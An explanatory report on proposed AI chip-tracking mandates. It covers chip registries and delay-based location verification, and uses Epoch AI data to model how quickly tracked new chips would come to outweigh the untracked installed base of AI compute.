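# How quickly a chip-tracking mandate would come to cover most AI compute

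## What does it mean for tracking to cover a share of AI compute?

A chip-tracking mandate is a law under which AI chips sold after a set date must be listed in an official registry, have a means of verifying their location, or both. When such a law takes effect, data centres around the world already hold many chips that nobody has to track, and those chips keep working. But the world's AI compute (computing power) grows fast, and newer chips generally outperform older ones, so the older chips' share of the total shrinks every year, even if none are switched off. How fast that share shrinks largely determines how long a mandate takes to cover most AI compute.

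### AI chips, and why governments want to find them

An AI chip is a processor built for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to verify rules on large training runs, uses the term only for chips that work well when linked in large numbers. Developers train a single model on hundreds or thousands of these chips, joined by fast connections, for weeks or months. The definition includes Google's TPUs and Nvidia's A100 and H100, but excludes gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 because their connections to other chips are slower.

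These chips are expensive and fairly rare. An essay in *Asterisk* magazine, written when the A100 and H100 were the most common chips for advanced AI, put their price at $10,000 to $40,000 each. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022.

One reason to track AI chips is smuggling. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and traders have evaded the rules, often through shell companies in third countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that 100,000 controlled chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told the magazine that the Bureau of Industry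 and Security, which writes the US export rules, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the initial export. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the same problem, writing that export controls presuppose checks on the user after the sale but don't provide them.

The other reason to track chips is to oversee how people use them. If a government limits the training of dangerous models, or two governments want to check each other's compliance with a treaty, someone has to know who holds large numbers of chips. Otherwise a developer could open one data centre to inspectors and train a forbidden model in another. Small leaks matter less here than they do for export control, because a few hundred untracked chips aren't enough for a frontier training run.

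### Two ways to track a chip

A registry is a list of chips and their owners. Manufacturers already mark AI chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove, according to Asterisk. The registry would pair each number with an owner, update the entry at every sale, and note when a chip breaks or goes out of use. Cars, shares and fissile material all have similar registries. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a registry in which producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer, and the record covers each chip from fabrication to data centre to destruction.

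Shavit would start tracking even earlier, at the factory. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features small enough for efficient AI training, so monitors could count each plant's output and then follow the wafers through cutting and packaging to the final owner. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the registry. These inspections matter because a registry contains only what people have reported, so if an owner resells a server without reporting it, the entry stays out of date until someone checks.

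Location verification deals with this weakness. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines it as confirming an asset's location by cryptographic or similarly secure means, so that the verifier knows nobody has faked the location. IAPS considers schemes based on communication delay the most promising. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because attackers can spoof GPS signals, and the signals often fail to penetrate data centre walls.

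To locate a chip, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a message. The chip replies, using a secret key stored on the silicon to show which chip it is, and the server times the round trip. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, a signal on the internet travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must lie within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where the circles around them overlap.

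An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal speed allows. A delay widens the area the chip could be in, and a chip whose possible locations span half the globe invites an investigation. The method locates a chip only roughly, but usually well enough to tell whether it is still in the country that imported it. AI Frontiers reports research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

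Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. That person could then presumably answer location checks from somewhere else. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead, and in small-scale tests they re-identified up to 100% of chips.

### Why a mandate starts with new chips

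Before chips are sold, regulators deal with only a handful of companies, which can add identifiers and security features during production. After the sale, the chips have many owners, some of whom may not want the chips found. Shavit acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme required, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise proposes its stronger protections for later generations of chips.

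A retrofit could bring some chips under tracking after they have been delivered. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's chips already have the hardware that location checks need, so the company would only have to issue an update to the firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip). This would be cheap, but it would work only on chips whose owners install the update, and smugglers have good reason not to. Shavit raises a related problem with his own monitoring firmware. If a manufacturer has approved earlier versions without the monitoring, the chip also needs a safeguard against going back to one of them.

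All the AI chips delivered before a mandate such as the proposed US Chip Security Act takes effect would form an installed base. Some of these chips may come under tracking later, but it is safest to start by counting them all as untracked.

### Stock, additions and the untracked share

The compute stock is all the computing power that exists at a given moment. Additions are the computing power delivered in a given quarter or year. If the stock is the water in a bathtub, additions are the water that runs in from the tap during that period.

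Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, all untracked, when the mandate takes effect. All compute added after that date is tracked, and new chips add 50 units in the first year, 100 in the second and 200 in the third. Suppose also that no chips are retired during this time.

| End of year | Blue water added that year | Total in the bath | Clear water as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
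| 0 | none | 100 litres | 100% |
| 1 | 50 litres | 150 litres | 67% |
| 2 | 100 litres | 250 litres | 40% |
| 3 | 200 litres | 450 litres | 22% |

Suppose a mandate tracks every new chip sold, and first-year sales add half as much compute as already exists. At the end of that year, two-thirds of all compute is still untracked. An official could truthfully announce that the mandate covers 100% of new sales while most of the world's compute remains untracked. If sales grow each year, most compute is tracked by the end of the third year, even if no older chips are retired. Growth speeds up this shift: if sales stayed at their first-year level, 40% of compute would still be untracked after three years.

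The clear part is the untracked share:

untracked share = compute of untracked chips ÷ (compute of untracked chips + compute of tracked chips)

The untracked share of compute falls faster if chips made before the mandate are retired first. If the mandate misses some new chips, the amount of untracked compute keeps rising.

Measuring a share of compute also requires a unit. Counting chips is simplest, but it gives a five-year-old chip the same weight as this year's model. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from a chip's specifications on paper.

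Counting compute may still be too generous to old hardware. What often matters for policy is frontier-relevant compute, the hardware that could still contribute to training or running the most capable models of its day. Take an invented stock of two million chips, half of them tracked:

| Group | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untracked, older generation | 600,000 | 0.5 | 300,000 |
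| Untracked, H100 class | 400,000 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Tracked, new generation | 1,000,000 | 2.3 | 2,300,000 |

Half of the chips are untracked, but they hold only 23% of the compute (700,000 of 3 million H100e). If the older generation is no longer used for frontier work, the untracked share falls to 15% (400,000 of the remaining 2.7 million H100e). All three figures are correct for the same set of chips, so a claim that tracking covers "most chips" means little without a stated unit. The frontier figure is the least certain because it depends on a judgement about which hardware still counts.

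### What earlier writers said about the gap

Shavit urged starting hardware measures promptly, arguing that the sooner they begin, the more chips they can apply to. He also suggested that the chips already sold might gradually matter less "with Moore's Law", the long-running tendency of chips to improve with each generation. He gave no dates for either point.

He was more concerned with the amount of unmonitored compute than with its share. Old chips and less efficient training on ordinary hardware set a minimum size below which a verifier cannot be sure of detecting a training run. In the bathtub example, the 100 litres of clear water are still there in year three.

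In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose putting a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip to verify or enforce rules on its use. This would do much more than tracking, but they wrote that even if every new data-centre chip had one, large quantities of recent chips would not, and people could use those to break the rules. They therefore proposed a "census" of existing chips, drawn from chip makers' records and any government registries, followed by a recall and retrofit of some of them.

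They expected the census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres. They did not expect it to be complete, since a government might pressure companies under its jurisdiction to falsify their records. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), similarly proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server builders such as Dell and Supermicro, and supplementing them with physical inspections.

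If a census works, the untracked share depends heavily on what legally counts as tracking. A registry could cover much of the installed base through paperwork, perhaps within months. Location verification would need working firmware on each existing chip, and Aarne and Petrie's scheme would need new hardware.

They are less worried than Shavit about the remaining old chips and conclude that governing the moving frontier will probably be enough. Better algorithms let a fixed quantity of hardware achieve more each year, but the same advances also help whoever has the most compute, and those actors can use their lead to build defences. If this conclusion is right, a falling untracked share is real progress, but it is much less reassuring if the danger lies in some fixed capability that old chips will eventually be able to reach.

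In a note on data coverage, Epoch AI explains that its sales figures start between 2022 and 2024, depending on the company. It says the missing earlier sales matter little because computing power has grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. This implies that a mandate tracking every new chip would cover most compute within about two years if that growth continued. Epoch AI was describing past shipments and does not draw this inference itself.

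None of these statements is a projection. The closest thing to one is a footnote in Ånestrand's *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay on hardware built to enforce AI rules. He assumes that the stock of compute grows 1.65-fold a year and calculates that new chips would match everything installed before them in about 1.4 years, the time the stock takes to double. To allow for slower production, delivery and installation, he estimates three to five years for replacing a large fraction of the world's compute, and he acknowledges that many of his assumptions might not hold. The 1.4 years may well be too long, because his growth factor is half the 3.3 that Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives for the years since 2022. However, when new chips equal the old stock, half of all compute is still untracked.

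## How much AI compute exists, and how fast is it growing?

How quickly a mandate would cover most AI compute depends on how much compute exists when it starts and how fast new compute is added. Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, so both numbers must be estimated. Epoch AI's chip sales database is the obvious source, since it has quarterly data for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon.

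### From company accounts to chip counts

Epoch AI uses revenue to estimate how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI takes the revenue from AI computing products that Nvidia reports each quarter, divides it among chip models using what Nvidia says on earnings calls, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For example, Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of compute revenue for the year to January 2025, and Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100-class chip in 2024 at about $28,000. If Nvidia had sold only H100-class chips that year, it would have sold roughly 3.6 million. The real calculation is more complicated because Nvidia was also selling the H20, a weakened and cheaper chip for China, and the first chips of its next generation, Blackwell.

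The prices come from press reports and analysts, who disagree with each other, but the result can be checked against Nvidia's shipment figures. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is slightly above Huang's figure for Hopper and about 15% below his figure for Blackwell. If these differences are real, compute has grown somewhat faster than the model shows.

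Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't say how many it has. It buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips. In 2024 that revenue was $12.2 billion, of which 65% to 70%, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, came from custom processors and the rest from networking parts. Meta, the other main customer for the processors, reported spending about $1 billion, so Google spent roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion.

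Epoch AI then estimates the price of each TPU by adding up the costs of silicon, memory and packaging and applying an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. For the TPUv7, this gives a manufacturing cost of about $5,000 and a price of about $12,000. One research firm, whose figures for three older TPUs closely match Epoch AI's, puts the v7 at only $8,000, which would mean the same money bought 50% more chips. Two other reports give prices close to $12,000.

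This sort of estimate can be far off, as one for Amazon's Trainium2 chips was. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large data-centre sites Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic held about 1.3 million of the chips. It put the total at 2.5 million, based on a guess that the two sites held around half of all Trainium2s in existence. In February 2026 Amazon said that it had just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the switch to Amazon's number the following month, and data-centre evidence now only supplements it.

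For AMD and the Chinese designer Cambricon, Epoch AI again starts from revenue. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 Ascend chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses a number near the top of that range because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail and the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

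### How large the stock is

An Nvidia B200, from the Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e) by peak 8-bit operations, an A100 as about 0.3 and an H20 as 0.15. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit operations because the major AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. The conversion works best for training, which Epoch AI says usually depends more on raw computing speed than on how fast a chip can move data. For other jobs, two chips with the same H100e rating can perform quite differently.

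The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million H100e when Epoch AI released the database on 8 January 2026. That total covered sales up to about autumn 2025. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put cumulative sales at roughly 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also put the number of physical chips at about 20 million in late 2025, so the average AI chip sold up to then had about the computing power of one H100.

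Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's May figures imply that companies had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025. Multiplying these two rounded numbers gives about 31 million H100e by mid-2026, of which about 19 million arrived in the preceding twelve months. These totals are estimates, not figures taken from Epoch AI's database, which it updated again on 24 November 2026, according to its *AI chips*.

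These totals count delivered chips, including some that are not yet running. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by late that year it took weeks. For a mandate that applies to new sales, the delivered total is the right number to use, because chips sold but not yet installed when the law takes effect would also be untracked.

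### How far off the total could be

Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals for many of its estimates, and in most of them the upper bound is about twice the lower. The width varies by chipmaker. For the third quarter of 2025, the January edition estimates 541,000 Nvidia B300 chips, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000, and 51,000 Google TPUv7 chips, with an interval of 24,000 to 78,000. Amazon's rows have no intervals, and Epoch AI warns in a note on Huawei's rows not to take them too literally.

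Revisions can also be large. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the compute in Google's TPUs by 36%, mostly because it concluded that Google had moved to newer models sooner than previously assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only about 5%. The cut to the Amazon estimate removed only about 0.7 million H100e, under 5% of the world total at the time, because a Trainium2 counts as two-thirds of an H100.

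Epoch AI's total excludes gaming cards, chips for self-driving cars, and Meta's and Microsoft's own AI chips, though Epoch AI says those two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon. It also omits older chips, because the series begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers. These omissions make the total too low. But Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, which makes the total too high. It thinks many chips from 2023 and earlier are still in service and that retirements have only a small effect on the total, because sales have grown so much since.

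If Epoch AI overstates sales by 20% in every quarter, the forecast of the untracked share doesn't change, because old and new compute are both 20% too high and the ratio between them stays the same. Errors distort the forecast when they affect some years more than others. An undercount of Blackwell, for example, would lower the estimate for recent sales but not for earlier ones.

### Why the growth figures differ

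Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI compute, and they look inconsistent until one checks what each of them measures.

| Growth | What grew | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3x a year | Compute sold per quarter | 2022 to late 2025 |
| About 6x a year | Compute sold per quarter | 2023 |
| About 2.5x a year | Compute sold per quarter | Since 2024 |
| 2.7x | Newly installed compute | 2025 compared with 2024 |
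| About 3x | Total stock | During 2025 |
| 2.6x | Total stock | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a single exponential trend to the compute sold in each quarter since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This is the growth rate of additions to computing capacity, although Epoch AI described it as the growth rate of total capacity.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, and that since 2024 they had grown about 2.5-fold a year, or doubled every nine months. The 2023 jump followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when AI companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100. The 3.3 figure is an average over the boom and the steadier period after it. The interval around it doesn't help much here because it assumes a constant growth rate, and the later analysis suggests that the rate wasn't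 constant.

The January trend is probably also a little too steep because AMD, Huawei and Amazon all enter the data in early 2024, which makes their first recorded sales look like sudden growth. Epoch AI says that these makers accounted for less than 10% of chip production at the time and that the effect is likely minimal. In its January table, however, they account for about 25% of the compute sold that quarter, although more than half of that share was Amazon's, a figure Epoch AI later cut. The 2.5 figure doesn't have this problem because it starts when all five main makers are already in the data.

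For a mandate that starts soon, 2.5 is therefore the better starting point, well below 3.3 but far above Ånestrand's 1.65.

The last two rows of the table describe the stock, which grows at its own rate:

growth of the stock over a year = 1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, it began the year at about 7 million and gained about 13 million. In the year to mid-2026 it began at about 12 million and gained about 19 million, a 2.6-fold increase. When additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. The stock grew faster than 2.5-fold in 2025 because additions had risen so sharply and recently that the older stock was small compared with them. Part of the slowdown from 3-fold to 2.6-fold would therefore have happened even if additions had kept growing exactly 2.5-fold a year.

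Epoch AI also sees some evidence that growth in additions has weakened further since 2024, but says the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. A few more quarters of data should make it clearer whether the 2.5 figure is already out of date.

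Some faster growth rates describe single companies or sites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. These rates can exceed the world's because the leading companies have been taking a larger share of the total. They are therefore unsuitable for estimating how fast untracked chips become a small part of the world's compute. The growth in capacity for running AI agents is also unsuitable. Epoch AI puts it at 4.6-fold over the year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

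### More chips, or better chips?

The amount of compute being added grows because companies sell more chips and each chip does more. These two factors affect the untracked share of compute only through their product. How much each contributes matters to anyone who has to find, register or inspect chips one at a time, and it determines how fast the untracked share of chips falls.

Epoch AI's January table lists both chip counts and H100-equivalents (H100e), so one can work out the split. The sums below cover only Nvidia and Google because the table has no 2023 data for the other makers.

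| Third quarter of | Chips sold | Compute sold (H100e) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.66 million | 0.39 million | 0.60 |
| 2024 | 1.62 million | 1.02 million | 0.62 |
| 2025 | 1.81 million | 3.17 million | 1.75 |

Between 2023 and 2024, almost all the growth came from chip numbers, which rose 2.5-fold while the average chip barely improved. The following year, chip numbers rose by only about 12%, but compute per chip nearly tripled as Nvidia replaced Hopper with Blackwell and sales of the weak H20 largely stopped. Over the two years, each grew about 1.7-fold a year on average, so either year alone gives a misleading picture of where the growth comes from.

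Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 2.9 times as much compute in the third quarter of 2025 as a year earlier, but slightly fewer chips (1.03 million, down from 1.07 million). Epoch's model seems to undercount Blackwells, so the true number of chips may well have risen. The comparison also depends on what counts as a chip. Each Blackwell package contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon), and Huang's original claim of 6 million Blackwells counted dies. Counted that way, Nvidia's unit sales rose about 1.8-fold over the year and the performance of each die rose about 1.6-fold. A registry would have to decide whether to list packages or dies.

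The longer record also suggests that growth in AI compute is split fairly evenly between more chips and better chips. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips has improved by roughly 1.6-fold a year since 2015. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025), which uses data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, finds that the number of chips and the performance per chip in the leading systems each grew about 1.6-fold a year. Together that makes almost 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold rate for worldwide additions since 2024. The agreement is partly luck, because the paper's figures are for the largest individual machines, and the number of chips in one machine can grow faster or slower than the number sold worldwide.

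These figures are all measurements or estimates of what has already happened. The compute forecast published in 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that chip production will grow 1.65-fold a year and performance per chip 1.35-fold, or about 2.2-fold combined. Its growth rate for chip numbers is close to the historical one, so most of the gap between 2.2 and the measured 2.5 comes from slower expected growth in performance per chip.

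Growth in compute purchases can also be estimated from spending and chip cost-effectiveness. The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70% in 2025, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two implies that the compute companies buy grew about 2.2-fold. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold that year, but the two figures needn't match closely because capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment.

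The newest detailed figures are for Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, to roughly 800,000, and their total compute doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful, which Epoch AI attributes to a shift towards more powerful TPU models. Annualizing this growth would be a mistake, because four doublings in a row would mean sixteenfold growth, far more than anything in the worldwide figures since 2022.

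## How fast would new tracked chips outweigh the untracked ones?

A simple model turns these growth figures into a forecast. It assumes that additions of compute grow by the same factor every year, before and after the mandate, that owners never retire a chip, and that the mandate covers every new one. The last two assumptions are unrealistic, but they bias the forecast in opposite directions and leave the growth factor as the model's only input.

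### Deriving the formula

The growth factor, g, is the compute companies deliver in one year divided by what they delivered the year before. If g is 2.5 and companies deliver 30 million H100e in the last year before the mandate, they delivered 12 million the year before (30 ÷ 2.5), 4.8 million the year before that, then 1.9 million, and so on. Even if this series continued forever, it would add up to only 50 million H100e. This total is the installed base, and all of it is untracked.

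In the first year of the mandate, companies deliver 75 million H100e (30 × 2.5), all of it tracked. This brings the stock to 125 million, 2.5 times what it was. Because deliveries grow at a steady rate, each number in the new series of yearly deliveries (75, 30, 12, 4.8 and so on) is 2.5 times the corresponding number in the old series, so the total is also 2.5 times as large. The stock grows by the same factor each year, so after two years it is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times its original size, and after t years it is g^t times its original size.

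Meanwhile the untracked compute stays at 50 million H100e. If S is the stock on the day the mandate starts, then

untracked share after t years = S ÷ (S × g^t) = 1 ÷ g^t = g^(−t)

S cancels out, so the untracked share doesn't depend on the size of the installed base. After two years at g = 2.5, the share is 1 ÷ 6.25, or 16%, whether the installed base was 5 million or 500 million H100e when the mandate began.

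A policymaker will usually want to know the reverse: how many years pass before the share falls to some target f, such as 10%? The stock must grow to 1/f times its starting size, which for 10% means tenfold. Natural logarithms (ln) give the number of yearly multiplications by g that this takes:

years to reach share f = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

For a target of 10% and g = 2.5, that is 2.303 ÷ 0.916, or about 2.5 years. The same sum for other targets and growth factors gives this table:

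| Growth in yearly additions | Years to 50% | Years to 10% | Years to 5% | Years to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.7 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 11.4 |
| 2x | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 2.5x | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 3.3x | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Epoch AI finds that newly added compute has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it doubles every nine months, so the untracked share halves every nine months, to 50% after nine months, 25% after eighteen and 12.5% after twenty-seven. The share takes two and a half years to fall from 100% to 10%, and another two and a half to fall from 10% to 1%.

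The 3.3-fold row uses Epoch AI's average growth rate since 2022, which includes the 2023 boom and is probably too fast for a forecast. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the growth of compute production from there would require dramatic economic changes.

The two slower rows probably err the other way, overstating the time, because they assume that deliveries grew slowly in the past too. Deliveries have in fact grown fast, so recent ones already make up most of the stock. Suppose annual growth in deliveries dropped from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold on the day the mandate began. Companies would then deliver 45 million H100e in the first year, 67.5 million in the second and about 101 million in the third, against an installed base of 50 million. The untracked share would reach 10% after about 4.4 years. The table gives 5.7 years for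 that growth rate because, if deliveries had always grown 1.5-fold a year, the installed base would be three times the last year's deliveries instead of 1.7 times.

Older chips have lost their share in this way before. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and that older generations tend to make up less than half of it around four years after their introduction. At that growth rate, the formula gives about ten months for untracked chips to fall to half of the total, counting from when companies stop delivering them. The four years are longer because they count from a generation's introduction and include the time Nvidia keeps selling it. The two figures are consistent if Nvidia sells a typical generation for about three years. At the time of the estimate, Hopper chips alone held 77% of Nvidia's total, which left at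 most 23% for everything older.

### A mandate starting on 1 January 2027

Suppose a mandate takes effect on 1 January 2027. The world will probably have about 50 million H100e by then. Companies had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, including 13 million that year. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, to about 33 million, the stock will reach 53 million. The estimate of 31 million for mid-2026 implies a slightly lower total. On that estimate, 11 million arrived in the first half of the year, and at the same growth rate about 17 million would follow in the second, bringing the stock to 48 million.

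Companies add about 30 million H100e in 2026, and about 50 million untracked H100e exist when the mandate starts. The derivation above uses the same numbers, so recent history fits the assumption of steady growth quite well.

| End of year | Tracked compute added that year | Total stock | Untracked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | none | 50 million H100e | 100% |
| 2027 | 75 million H100e | 125 million H100e | 40% |
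| 2028 | 188 million H100e | 313 million H100e | 16% |
| 2029 | 469 million H100e | 781 million H100e | 6.4% |
| 2030 | 1,172 million H100e | 1,953 million H100e | 2.6% |

On this path, tracked chips overtake untracked ones in early October 2027. The untracked share falls to 10% in July 2029, 5% in April 2030 and 1% in January 2032. These dates are calculated from published estimates, not taken from a published forecast. Using 48 or 53 million as the starting stock, with the matching additions for 2026, changes the untracked share at the end of 2027 by only about one percentage point.

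Cruder inputs give nearly the same answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the stock at more than 15 million H100e. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, projected that companies would produce another 25 million in 2026. If the stock was 15 million at the end of 2025, the installed base at the end of 2026 is 40 million, a fifth smaller than the newer estimate. If production grows 2.5-fold a year, companies add 62.5 million in 2027, and the untracked share at the end of that year is 40 ÷ 102.5, or 39%. It falls to about 15%, 6% and 2.5% at the ends of the next three years. The smaller stock hardly matters because chips added in 2026 make up about 60% of the installed base in both cases.

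The amount of untracked compute never shrinks in this model. At the end of 2030, the old chips still provide all 50 million H100e, though they are less than 3% of the stock. Dean expects the two or three largest AI companies to have about 15 to 20 million H100e each at the end of 2027. The untracked chips would total roughly three times what one of those companies has, though they would be spread across many owners.

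The later dates also depend on growth continuing for longer, which makes them less reliable. Dean projects that AI data centres will need 700 watts per H100e in 2026 and 550 in 2027. If the requirement kept falling at that rate, the 2030 stock of almost 2 billion H100e would still draw about 520 gigawatts, more than eight times the 62 gigawatts he projects for all AI data centres in 2027. Growth may well slow before 2030. The date for the 50% mark is much more reliable, because reaching it takes only nine months of growth.

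### Counting chips gives a slower answer

The formula also works for numbers of chips. The only change is that g becomes the yearly growth in the number of chips sold, which is lower than the growth in compute. Dean's forecast of 1.65-fold growth in chip production and about 2.25-fold growth in compute gives these waits:

| Untracked share falls to | Years, counting chips (1.65x) | Years, counting compute (2.25x) |
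|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 5.7 |

Tracked chips take about 60% longer to reach a given share of all chips than to reach the same share of total compute. Three years after the mandate starts, 22% of all chips are untracked, but they hold only 9% of the compute. The compute share would matter more to a government estimating how much training capacity lay outside its registry, and the chip share to an inspectorate that had to find the remaining chips one by one.

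Even the 4.6 years may be too short, depending on what counts as a chip. Dean measures production in H100-sized pieces of silicon, and chips are getting bigger. He expects Nvidia's Rubin chip to perform about six times as many operations per second as an H100, with about 2.4 times as much silicon and 2.5 times the performance per square millimetre. Dean would count one Rubin chip as about 2.4 chips, but a registry of finished packages would list it as one.

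If the average chip grew in size as fast as Nvidia's leading model over those three years, the number of packages sold would rise only about 1.23-fold a year. Untracked packages would then take 11 years to fall to 10% of the total. This is an extreme case, because in practice owners would have retired most of the old packages long before then. But a mandate's sponsors could truthfully announce 90% coverage after about three years or about eleven, depending on the unit they chose.

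### Published projections

Nobody appears to have published a year-by-year forecast of the share of compute that would come from chips with tracking or other built-in mechanisms. Dean's forecast comes closest, since it gives yearly production from 2023 to 2027 in both H100e and H100-sized pieces of silicon. He was not writing about tracking, but readers can use his table to do so by counting everything produced through the end of 2026 as untracked.

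Dean's forecast has been fairly accurate so far. He expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 10% below Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Dean leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100.

For the years after 2027, he says only that limits on silicon wafer production would slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year. If chip efficiency kept improving at his rate of 1.35-fold a year, the amount of compute added each year would grow about 1.7-fold annually. The table below adds up his production figures since 2023 and extends them at these slower rates. The shares, and everything after 2027, are calculations from his figures.

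| End of year | Untracked share of compute | Untracked share of silicon |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 42% | 57% |
| 2028 | 21% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 26% |
| 2030 | 6% | 19% |

If growth slows after the first year, the untracked share of compute falls to 10% in early 2030, less than a year later than with steady 2.5-fold growth. The untracked share of silicon doesn't reach 10% until 2033. The slowdown affects the share of compute much less because new chips already provide more than half of total compute when it begins.

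The best-known estimate for built-in mechanisms is longer. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to make such mechanisms secure enough. Ansari cites the same research for a further four years until "sufficiently widespread deployment", for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari cites the estimate for mechanisms that go well beyond tracking, namely on-chip meters that count a chip's computations and would have to withstand an owner's attempts to disable them.

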